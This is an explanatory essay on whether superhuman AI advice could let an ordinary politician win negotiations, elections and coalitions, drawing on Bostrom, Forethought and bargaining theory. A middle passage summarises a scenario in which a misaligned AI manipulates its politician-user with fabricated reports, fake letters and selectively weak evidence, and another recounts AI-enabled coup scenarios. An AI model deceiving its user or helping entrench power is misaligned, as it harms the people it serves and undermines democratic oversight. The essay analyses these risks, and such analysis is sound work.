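# Superhuman strategic advice in negotiation, diplomacy, elections and coalition-building

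## Whether advice alone can win political contests

Skill at dealing with people helps decide some political contests, along with money, numbers and force. Negotiators who judge the other side correctly get better terms, and party managers who know which members are wavering win votes that careless managers lose. AI systems already give advice on such work. A much better AI adviser might let an otherwise ordinary politician beat her rivals repeatedly, perhaps permanently. Whether it could depends on several separate claims that people often treat as one.

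An invented case helps to separate advice from other sources of power. Ruth Dekker leads a party with 31 of the 150 seats in a national parliament. Her party has about as much money as the others, she owns no newspapers, and no general owes her a favour. She does have an AI system that she consults before every meeting, vote and campaign decision. Before coalition talks, it advises her to open with a demand for the agriculture ministry, which she can later give up, and not to mention the budget committee until the second day. It names nine members of another party who might break ranks on a housing bill and suggests what each would want to hear. During the campaign, it picks the districts she should visit. She reads its answers, ignores some, and goes into the meetings alone.

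People in politics have begun asking AI for more modest advice. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’ after aide*, 2026). The government said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

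### What counts as advice, and what counts as power

Dekker's system is an *advice-only AI*, meaning it answers its user's questions and takes no action in the world itself. People do all the speaking, signing and organising. The definition depends only on who acts, so the system is still advising if it writes a whole speech and Dekker delivers it. It becomes a *delegate* if it writes to the nine waverers on its own, or bargains with a rival's staff without her approval at each step.

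The idea comes from the "oracle" in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group on the book, lists the types of AI he distinguished. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others. Dekker, for example, can ask an oracle what a sovereign would do in her place and then do it. Restricting an AI to advice therefore need not restrict what it knows how to achieve. It does limit how well the advice is carried out, because one person with limited hours and a face that shows her feelings has to do the work.

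Much of the writing on oracles is about whether they would be safe for the people who question them. Bostrom also noted that someone could misuse an oracle that worked exactly as intended. Dekker's case is of that kind, because her adviser is honest and does its best for her. The open question is how much she can gain from its advice.

*Social means* are persuasion, bargaining, alliance-building and agenda-setting. *Material means* are force, wealth and technology. An adviser could answer questions about either. An oracle that supplies the blueprint for a new weapon gives its user a material advantage, even though it provides only text, so the claim about social skill excludes that case. The claim also has to set aside the adviser itself, which is a piece of technology. Dekker has no superior technology in the sense that she has nothing her rivals lack except the adviser.

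*Coercive power* is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, whether the force is one's own or borrowed from a state or an ally. Borrowed force makes persuasion harder to separate from coercion, because a candidate who persuades enough voters can gain command of the police. Coercion also depends on cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to take over a state, points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers who cooperate. A prime minister who bargains her way into office and then jails the opposition has won by social means only up to the first arrest.

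The most that advice could win is what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or anything else that is big enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that whether a lead is big enough depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might fall well short today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The value of skill also depends on circumstances, so an adviser that is decisive when only one politician has it may be worth very little once they all do.

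Readers of Bostrom often cite the Spanish conquests. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter offered the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and hostage-taking explained much of their success, and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find local malcontents, and might serve as "strategic advisor" to one side in a war between human factions. He has a point that a winning coalition may need only a few people at its centre. But the Spaniards also had better weapons and immunity to the diseases they carried, so the conquests can't show what alliance-building would have achieved without these advantages.

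### Three outcomes

Dekker could win one contest (such as a coalition negotiation or an election), win most of her contests over several years, or reach a position from which nobody can remove her.

If the advice raises her chance in every evenly matched contest from 50% to 60%, and no contest affects the next, she has a 75% chance of winning a majority of eleven contests and about a 0.4% chance of winning them all. Even with a 95% chance in each contest, she would still have about a 43% chance of losing at least one. A modest edge is therefore enough to make someone likely to win most contests, but even a huge edge does not make her irremovable merely by repetition. In real politics, contests do affect each other. A victory can bring office and patronage that help with the next fight, and it can also frighten the losers into working together.

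Dekker is irremovable if the contests that could unseat her no longer happen or no longer count. The extreme case is a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy from inside or outside. A democratic world republic could qualify, though its presidents would presumably still come and go, so an order can be permanent without keeping any one person in power. The version relevant to Dekker is one in which she personally stays in power, and it can be limited to her own country, where no vote, party revolt or coup can remove her.

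People often use evidence for one outcome as evidence for another. An experiment in which an AI out-argues people is evidence about a single conversation. A long run of election victories is some evidence for the second outcome, but weak evidence for the third if the winner would have left office after a defeat.

### Five premises

The argument that advice alone could lead to lasting dominance needs all of the following to be true.

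1. Political skill can go well beyond that of the best humans.
2. The skill survives its passage through a person.
3. Skill turns into large gains, and the parties' positions do not cap those gains.
4. Rivals neither combine against the winner nor catch up.
5. The gains last without force.

Winning one contest takes much less than securing an irremovable position. Dekker has to carry out the advice competently (premise 2), skill has to be able to swing the contest (a weak form of premise 3), and her advice has to be better than her opponent's that day. A good human consultant might supply such advice. Winning for years also requires premise 4 and a larger, more dependable edge. Only the irremovable position needs premise 5 as well.

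**Skill beyond the best humans.** The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote when GPT-3 was new, gives one reason to expect room above the human level. It suggests that some ways of persuading people work only after a great deal of refinement on a particular sort of target. No human persuader has enough conversations to do that refining, but a system with data from millions of them could. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation, and he expected progress to be gradual, with people's defences improving alongside. The opposing view is that political results depend so heavily on chance and on facts hidden from everyone that extra ability soon stops helping; researchers dispute where that ceiling lies. The case for room above the human level would be stronger if AI advisers beat expert human advisers by wider margins with each generation of systems. It would be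 weaker if those margins flattened out while the systems kept improving at other things.

**Advice must pass through a person.** Kokotajlo's essay also describes an adviser very close to Dekker's. His "Coach" never talks to the target. The user gives it the conversation so far and everything known about the other person, and it explains how to persuade them. He thought a chatbot too weak to be a good conversation partner might still coach well, by predicting how the target would react. Still, Dekker may deliver a good line badly, or the meeting may turn to something she didn't ask about. She may also reject sound advice because she can't tell it from unsound advice, or never receive it because it stays on an aide's phone.

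*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) uses a simple case to show when it is rational to follow advice one cannot judge. A prize lies behind one of *N* doors, and an oracle that may be hostile knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/*N*. If the oracle is friendly with probability *p*, and a hostile one would name an empty door, a player who obeys it wins with probability *p*. The player should therefore obey whenever *p* is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, obeying an oracle that is only 20% likely to be friendly doubles the player's chances. A chess player in a nearly lost position is in the same situation. By this reasoning, a politician facing almost certain defeat has good grounds to do whatever the adviser tells her, whereas a front-runner has more to lose from bad advice and more reason to second-guess it. The most direct test of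 whether advice alone can win political contests is to have the same AI negotiate once by itself and once through a person. A small gap between the results would favour the view that advice is enough.

**Large gains.** The value of Dekker's 31 seats depends on how her two rivals split the other 119. If they hold 60 and 59, any two of the three parties can form a majority, so she is as useful a partner as either of them despite having about half as many seats. If they hold 78 and 41, the largest party can govern alone and doesn't need her, however well she argues. What each side can do without the other limits what skilled bargaining can achieve. Someone who accepts premise 3 would answer that skill can change these limits. The 78-seat party would lose its majority if three members defected, and Dekker has a list of nine waverers.

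Kokotajlo remarked that a coach who made a user's requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. Suppose each waverer has a 10% chance of defecting when Dekker asks unaided and a 13% chance when she is coached, and that they decide independently. Her chance of getting at least three of the nine rises from about 5% to about 10%, so she would still fail about nine times in ten. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a large relative improvement in persuasion may not produce the large gains that the premise needs. Better evidence would come from cases in which parties with the same seats, money and alternatives got very different results depending on who bargained for them. If results closely follow seats and money, skill can explain little of the difference between parties.

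**Rivals.** Dekker's opponents can unite against her, and they can also get an adviser of their own. Forethought grants that if everyone had powerful AI, they could keep one another in check. But it worries that access will narrow as costs rise and governments pull development into fewer projects. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when progress is fast, a few months could mean a very large gap in capability. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle is evidence that people can build more, but also that any real system has limited resources, so somebody has to choose which users it serves.

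Kokotajlo also thought that equal tools might leave the balance of power unchanged, but that in practice bigger movements would use their money and data to build better ones. This is a problem for the claim about Dekker in particular, because if the best advice goes to whoever can pay for it, she can't get it with her ordinary means, and a richer rival who wins with it owes the victory partly to wealth. Her case would be stronger if she had exclusive access for a long time and if rivals preferred joining a winner to opposing one. It would be weaker if others could quickly copy what she had, or if coalitions have tended to form against whoever keeps winning.

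Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, but he attributed that stability to surveillance, mind control and other security technologies, which are material means. He also described another route, in which a moral code spreads because its followers favor one another, giving holdouts a reason to convert. Such an order could rest largely on social pressure, but it would still need some way to enforce compliance, and it would put nobody in particular in charge.

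In Forethought's scenarios, rulers replace the people they depend on with machines loyal only to them, which makes the rulers very hard to remove. The report also imagines a head of state asking an AI adviser how to get such machines into the army. If Dekker did this on an adviser's advice, the advice would have helped her begin, but force would be keeping her in office, so premise 5 would have failed even though she stayed. Evidence for the premise would have to come from people or parties that remained dominant for decades, through changes of leader and fortune, while their opponents were free to organise against them.

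The five premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to assign each a probability and multiply them together. An adviser far better than any human would presumably see a hostile coalition coming. It might tell Dekker to share out ministries, to let a rival take the credit for the housing bill, or to lose a vote now and then. So a strong version of premise 1 lends some support to premise 4. But every ministry she gives away to keep her rivals calm reduces the large gains she would make under premise 3.

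## How far political skill can exceed the best humans

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that an AI might have, and Dekker would want two of them in her adviser. *Strategizing* is the ability to plan for and achieve distant goals, including against intelligent opponents. *Social manipulation* is the ability to understand and persuade people, from a single official to a whole government. The other four (hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving AI itself) would mostly bring material advantages, so they fall outside the claim about social skill.

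Being able to name an ability doesn't show that anyone could be much better at it than the best humans. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, because careful play already guarantees a draw. In chess, however, it turned out to be possible to play far better than the best humans. Premise 1 holds only if politics is more like chess than noughts and crosses.

### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

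AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a general reason to think AI could exceed the best humans at politics. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting models will be so capable that sceptics' calculations about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. This forecast leaves open how much politics rewards extra ability. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra ability stops helping beyond a certain point because any competent player can force a draw.

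A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, makes a more specific argument using a hypothetical busy politician whose AI tries to convince her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. The AI tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report makes his foreign policy advice look bad, and constituents write in to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the letters. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest of it. She also takes the AI's warnings seriously because she once dismissed its doubts about an infrastructure bill, and her state later had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

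The politician in this story believes the AI because it has usually been right and because checking everything would make her slower than colleagues who don't, so the AI doesn't need brilliant rhetoric. The author thinks such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The author also assumes, for the sake of argument, that different AIs collude and that nobody has taken precautions.

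The AI in the story persuades the person who uses it, but Dekker needs to persuade nine waverers who don't use her adviser, have no experience of its being right, and get their news elsewhere. She could earn some of the same trust in person by passing on accurate advice until colleagues find that her vote counts are always correct. Good party whips already earn trust this way, so her advantage would be that she is right more often. How much more often she could be right depends partly on how predictable politics is.

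### The case for a low ceiling

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, but doubted it would have the same advantage in running companies and countries, where nobody can judge a strategy with confidence before trying it.

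Barak and Edelman compared two ways a company might use AI. An "AI advisor" simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, but people decide. It has to explain how a decision would improve something they can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. An "AI CEO" chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every possible sequence of replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the plan blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman thought the advisor could well be useful, but they saw little or no evidence that strategies nobody can explain would work in the real world.

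Dekker's system could do either job and still only give advice, since she could follow an inexplicable plan as easily as an explained one. Explained plans may also be better than the comparison suggests. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took people thousands of years to discover. An adviser might likewise find a deal that no human strategist would have thought of, and then explain it briefly. For example, it might explain that the smallest party will take the transport ministry instead of finance because its leader badly needs a railway station in her district.

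The argument for doubting elaborate strategies is that predictions get less accurate further into the future. Sophisticated weather forecasting methods are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days. Beyond that, errors grow until the best method does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra intelligence no longer improves the forecast.

Suppose errors in a politician's picture of a coalition double every month. If Dekker's adviser starts with a picture a thousand times more accurate than her rival's, she can make useful predictions about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another ten months would require a picture a million times more accurate than the rival's. The returns diminish steeply, but most coalition negotiations last less than ten months.

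She can also ask again every morning with the latest news, so she only has to choose the next few steps better than her opponents do, not foresee the whole year. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* similarly argued that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones, where it had an advantage. Much of politics is short-term by Barak and Edelman's own standard. For example, politicians learn whether an amendment has enough votes on the day they vote on it.

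Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that they had misapplied chaos theory. She wrote that its core result concerns systems that stay within a bounded range of states, where the starting conditions eventually stop mattering. Wealth and technology, she argued, have no bound on any relevant scale, and both have kept growing so far. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such a trend and that the rest is noise in the long run. Kosoy's objection seems stronger for economies than for parliaments. A party can hold at most all 150 seats, and the advantages that could grow without limit are mostly material, which the claim about Dekker excludes.

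### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman also used data from Dal Bó and colleagues on the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
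| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Some have argued that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. The average member of parliament scores less than one standard deviation above the mean, and lower than the average political scientist.

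One published reply was that if any other trait matters as well, selection for that trait will pull down leaders' average score, even if intelligence helps at every level. A rough calculation partly supports this. If parties picked the top person in every thousand on the sum of ten equally important, unrelated traits, one of them test ability, the people they picked would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on the test. But it would take about 23 such traits to bring the average down to the 0.7 of Swedish members of parliament. So modest scores are compatible with intelligence helping, but on these assumptions it would be a small part of what gets people into parliament.

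Getting into parliament is also different from doing well there. Voters and party members may prefer candidates they like, or candidates with local roots, and a single voter gains almost nothing by choosing more carefully. Barak and Edelman found it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer CEOs, since companies that pay so much would presumably have hired them already. This argument has some force for companies, where CEOs' average scores do rise with the size of the firm, but very little for elections. Edelman later agreed, in the discussion under the essay, that the point about CEOs might be the essay's weakest, because good evidence on how intelligence affects long-range planning is hard to find.

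The scores could even be encouraging for an adviser. Dekker already has whatever got her elected. If leaders are likeable, well connected and only moderately quick, advice could give them the quickness they lack. But ministers have long employed economists and political scientists, and governments with very clever staff still lose elections. This suggests that cleverness within the human range can do only so much for a leader. It is much weaker evidence about abilities far outside that range, which no army test has measured.

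### What poker players learned from Libratus

Poker professionals also thought for some time that they were safe from machines, because their game depends on hidden cards and bluffing. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top players at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet everything they have. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview about the match with Noam Brown, who led the team that built Libratus. At the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held. This was far more than a player normally learns about an opponent, but the professionals still lost. Brown thought people came away realising that poker had a much higher skill ceiling than they had believed.

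One of Libratus's discoveries was a use for *overbets*, which are bets much larger than the pot. With $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, or occasionally $150. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Opponents with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. Many top players had ignored overbets because bad players bet everything for no reason. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and Brown says that professionals now all train with bots.

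Experts can badly misjudge how much room they have to improve. Professional poker players had missed the value of overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, but could use them once they had seen them. Go players had refined their standard corner openings over thousands of years, and they revised some of them after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, came up with alternatives. The long history of politics is therefore weak evidence that politicians have found everything worth finding. Like overbets in poker, some effective political tactics may go unused because serious people associate them with fools.

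It is much harder to say that an AI would find them. Dharna and colleagues link successes like these to well-specified goals. Poker has fixed rules and a score in dollars, and a program can play as many practice hands as its owners will pay to compute. Even Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal at which AI systems have also done well, has fixed rules. Unlike Libratus's opponents, who could not ban overbets, Dekker's can change the rules of parliament if they have the votes.

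No one can replay an election, and Barak and Edelman explain why this makes learning difficult. If a system finds out whether it has succeeded only at the end, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows. With 50 steps and a 10% risk at each, only about one attempt in 200 avoids every dead end. When they wrote, *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, had seen little success outside games. Developers have since used it to teach language models mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer at once. An AI adviser will probably improve fastest at the parts of politics that give similarly quick feedback, such as predicting how members will vote this week, and would learn to make ten-year plans for a party much later, if at all.

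### Speed and persuasion

AI could also exceed human skill through speed. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, considers a future in which AI models guide governments' strategy and compete mostly against one another. He ran strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them react to one another's moves, and discussed the lessons with them. The evidence, which he calls anecdotal, suggested to him that AI strategists would trade dozens of moves a day, probing for advantage, and that even models aware of the risks of escalation could slide towards conflict. He doubts that leaders would ever hand over their decisions completely, but worries that events would move too fast for them to step in.

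This kind of strategy gains its advantage from trying many things quickly, so it needs no extraordinary foresight. But Dekker can make little use of it, because she can hold perhaps six meetings a day and her colleagues would notice if her position changed in every one. Also, every side in Mazarr's scenarios has a capable model, and he fears escalation with no lasting gain for anyone.

Barak and Edelman spent much less time on social manipulation than on strategy. They were sceptical that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, citing how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. A commenter replied that people are better at getting the bone than another dog would be, since they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The commenter added that some people are much more persuasive than others and that their methods are hard to learn, so intelligence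 helps with those methods too. Someone else observed that a rock is even harder to convince than a dog, because arguments only work on a listener with a fairly complex mind.

Given these replies, the dog example is a poor guide to what a persuader can do with adults, who understand arguments, promises and threats. But a persuader who wants to make a trade still needs something the other side wants. Dekker's adviser might work out exactly what each of the nine waverers wants, but Dekker might not be able to offer any of it.

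## What negotiating skill can and cannot win

A rival will agree to a deal only if it leaves him at least as well off as he would be without one. This limits what even a highly skilled negotiator can win by bargaining. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to work out where the limit lies and what determines how close a negotiator gets to it.

Suppose Dekker opens coalition talks with Pieter Holt, who leads a larger party. A joint government would be worth 100 points, which they can divide as ministries and policies. If the talks fail, Dekker goes into opposition, worth 20 points to her, and Holt governs with a more awkward partner, worth 50 to him. These are their *outside options*, what each gets without a deal. Negotiators call the best outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

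A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept. For a clear-headed negotiator this equals the value of the outside option, so Dekker should refuse anything below 20 and Holt anything below 50. The *surplus* is the value an agreement creates beyond the outside options, here 100 − 20 − 50 = 30. The *zone of possible agreement* contains every deal that both prefer to walking away, here any deal that gives Dekker between 20 and 50 points. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ideas to score AI negotiators.

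The best negotiator in the world could get Dekker 50 points at most, because Holt would walk away from any deal that was worse for him. A very bad negotiator would still get her about 20. If the two leaders ended up sharing the government equally, a journalist might call it a draw, although Dekker would have got the best deal she could.

### How bargainers divide the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for where in the zone two equally skilled bargainers would settle. They choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If Dekker gets *x* and Holt gets *y*, they maximise

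(*x* − 20)(*y* − 50), where *x* + *y* = 100.

Nash's rule gives 35 to Dekker and 65 to Holt, so each gains 15 and the product of their gains is 225. A split of 40 and 60 would give gains of 20 and 10, whose product is 200. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet. For example, the bargainers should waste nothing, and removing a deal they would not have chosen should not change the outcome.

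Economists often add a weight for unequal bargaining power. If Dekker takes a fraction *α* of the surplus, she ends up with 20 + 30*α*. It would take an impressive adviser to raise her fraction from a half to two thirds, which would bring her from 35 points to 40. She would gain the same five points with no improvement in skill if Holt's outside option fell from 50 to 40, for instance because his other possible partner fell in the polls.

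Nash's rule leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. A deal loses value to both sides with each round of waiting, and each side's *discount factor*, *δ*, is the fraction of the value that remains after one round.

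Leave the outside options aside for a moment, and let *x* be the share Dekker takes when she proposes and *y* the share Holt takes when he does. Dekker needs to offer Holt only as much as he would get by refusing and proposing next time, reduced by the cost of waiting. So 1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y*, where *δ*₂ is Holt's discount factor. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives Dekker's share when she goes first:

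*x* = (1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, Dekker gets about 53%, a little over half because she made the first offer. If hers is 0.95 and his is 0.9, she gets 69%. If those values are swapped, she gets 34%. They agree in the first round in every case, but being more patient still gets Dekker a larger share because Holt can work out how badly he would do by making her wait.

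When offers follow one another very quickly, the first-mover advantage disappears and the shares depend only on how fast each side loses from delay. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) gives each bargainer's share as the other's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates. If Dekker loses 1% a week from delay and Holt loses 2%, Dekker gets two thirds.

An adviser can help somewhat with patience. It can tell Dekker that Holt needs a deal before his party congress in three weeks, and talk her out of settling just because she is tired on a Friday night. But much of a negotiator's patience comes from resources. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), Muthoo points out that a union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and that Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before confronting the miners. He expects poor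 countries to get worse terms in trade talks for the same reason. Dekker has no more money than her rivals, so she can't buy much of this advantage.

Muthoo adds that the bargainer who is more afraid of a breakdown gets less. Advice might calm a politician who exaggerates the danger. It can't do much for one who really would lose the leadership if the talks failed, because her fear is accurate and Holt probably knows about it.

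### When an outside option helps

If bargainers always split the surplus evenly, any improvement in Dekker's outside option would get her a better deal. Suppose she and Holt have 100 points to divide and he has no outside option. With an option worth 40, she would get 40 plus half of the remaining 60, which is 70, and with an option worth 60 she would get 80.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected that this approach is naive. Equally patient bargainers would settle on 50 each if neither had anywhere else to go. Dekker can threaten to leave for an option worth 40, but Holt has no reason to believe her while he is offering 50, so the option changes nothing. If the option is worth 60, the threat is believable and Holt has to match it, so she gets exactly 60. An outside option matters only if the bargainer would really take it. This prediction performed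 well in the paper's experiment.

Muthoo illustrates the principle with a house that the seller values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. They would normally agree on £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 would not change that price, but one of £62,000 would raise it to £62,000. His other example is a thief who has stolen a million dollars and bargains with a corrupt policeman. They settle on a bribe of half a million whether the penalty for theft is a fine or decades in prison, because the policeman gets nothing by reporting the thief and so his threat to do it is not credible.

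Under the outside-option principle, Dekker and Holt would split the 100 points evenly if they were equally patient, because neither her option of 20 nor his of 50 beats an even split. Dekker would therefore need no special skill to get 50, the most she could ever get, rather than the 35 she got when they split the surplus.

Which answer is right depends on how the talks might end. If they can end only when one side chooses to leave, the outside-option principle applies. If a scandal or a court ruling might end them, Muthoo's analysis implies that what each side would have left affects the division even when neither would choose to leave. He also distinguishes *inside options*, which are what the parties get while they still disagree. If Holt is caretaker prime minister, he stays in office while the talks continue, so he is under less pressure to settle.

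An adviser could be quite valuable here just by knowing which case applied, since many politicians would spend weeks cultivating an alternative worth 40 that was never going to change the offer. But Dekker still can't get more than 50 on either account, because Holt's alternative is worth 50.

### Commitment and resolve

Within the zone of possible agreement, each side would accept less than it is asking for, and each knows this about the other. One way to win is to become unable to accept less. As the economist Thomas Schelling put it, in bargaining "weakness is often strength." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of this idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

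Muthoo quotes Schelling's example of union officials who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that negotiators who come back with less must be incompetent. The officials could then lose their jobs if they accept $1.60. Management can see this, so it has a new reason to pay $2.

Such a commitment works only if the side making it would lose a lot by backing down. When two sides make incompatible demands, the one with less to lose by backing down will usually do so. Muthoo suggests that a minority government in a strong democracy can therefore get better terms than a government that nobody elected. If both sides would lose a great deal by backing down, they may fail to agree, even though many deals would suit them both.

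Dekker could use the tactic by telling her party conference that she will resign if she doesn't get the finance ministry. A skilled adviser could choose a demand that Holt can barely accept, word the threat, and have her make it before Holt makes a promise of his own. But the threat works because she would lose her job or her reputation by breaking her word, and the adviser can't supply that. *Resolve* is the willingness to accept the harm from delay, deadlock or conflict rather than concede, and the person who would suffer that harm has to have it. If Dekker has already threatened to resign three times and stayed, better wording will not help much.

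*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, which he used as illustrations, and that his approach substitutes technical fixes and military force for political insight. This criticism seems to damage his reading of those crises more than the logic of commitment, since the union example depends on neither crisis. But it is a good reason to doubt that an adviser could pick the right commitment from theory alone. Holt might take a public ultimatum as an insult and look for another partner, and an adviser would have to know Holt to predict that.

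### Why bluffing makes honest people hard to believe

War is the extreme case of failed bargaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and they could instead agree on its likely result. He imagined two players who can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

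If state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B as fractions of what is at stake, the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. (Fearon assumes that the states can divide the stakes and do not enjoy gambling.) With an even chance of victory and costs of 0.2 each, the range is 30% to 70%. If A's army improves until it would win 70% of the time, the range shifts to 50% to 90%, so the worst deal A would accept is now the midpoint of the old range. Diplomats can still choose a point within the range, but where the range lies depends on material strength. Coalition talks that lead to a new election if they fail have much the same structure, since an election is also expensive and its result uncertain.

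States in this model should always find a deal, so Fearon looked for reasons they sometimes don't. One is *private information*, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't.

Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war against B, and fighting would do A damage equal to a tenth of the stakes. A doesn't know whether the damage to B would be one tenth or four tenths, and thinks the two equally likely. To avoid war, B would let A take up to 60% in the first case and up to 90% in the second. If A demands 60%, it is certain to get it. If A demands 90%, it gets 90% half the time and a war worth 40% the other half, for an average of 65%. The bigger demand is better for A on average, even though it brings an even chance of war.

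An adviser that could tell which kind of opponent B was would raise A's average by ten percentage points, to 75%, and there would be no war. Reading the other side is therefore one of the most valuable things an adviser could do.

A could also ask B how much a war would harm it. Fearon shows why this fails when B loses nothing by lying. If the answer affected A's demand, B would give whichever answer led to the smaller demand, true or not, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was accurate, but German leaders discounted it because Russia would have had a motive to say it even if it were false. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

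A side that knows more than its opponent may still fail to get a better deal, as Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region, and its chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar refused to make any real concession. Announcing that its army was better than the Russians thought would not have helped Japan, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. An adviser that gives only one side a more accurate picture may even make agreement harder, by widening the gap between what the two sides expect.

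To be believed, a signal has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would be unwilling to accept. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would be embarrassing at home to retract. Only the last is within Dekker's means. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down in public an *audience cost*. Her adviser can judge which audience would punish her and how severely, but she is the one who would be punished. Such signals also carry some risk of conflict, because two leaders who have both promised never to back down may end up in the fight they were trying to avoid.

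Private information can also block ordinary trades. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them, when either might value it more. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless someone forces the two to take part or an outsider pays a subsidy.

For example, suppose the value of a good to the buyer and its value to the seller are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer values the good at least 25 points more than the seller does, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so the two sides lose about 16% of the total possible gain.

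Better arguments or a cleverer sequence of offers can't recover this loss while the information stays hidden. An adviser could recover some of it by using Holt's past votes, his donors or the subjects he avoids to work out what he wants. If Dekker knew Holt's reservation value, she could offer him slightly more than that and keep nearly all of the surplus, provided he believed the offer was final. Holt could respond by revealing less or by planting misleading clues.

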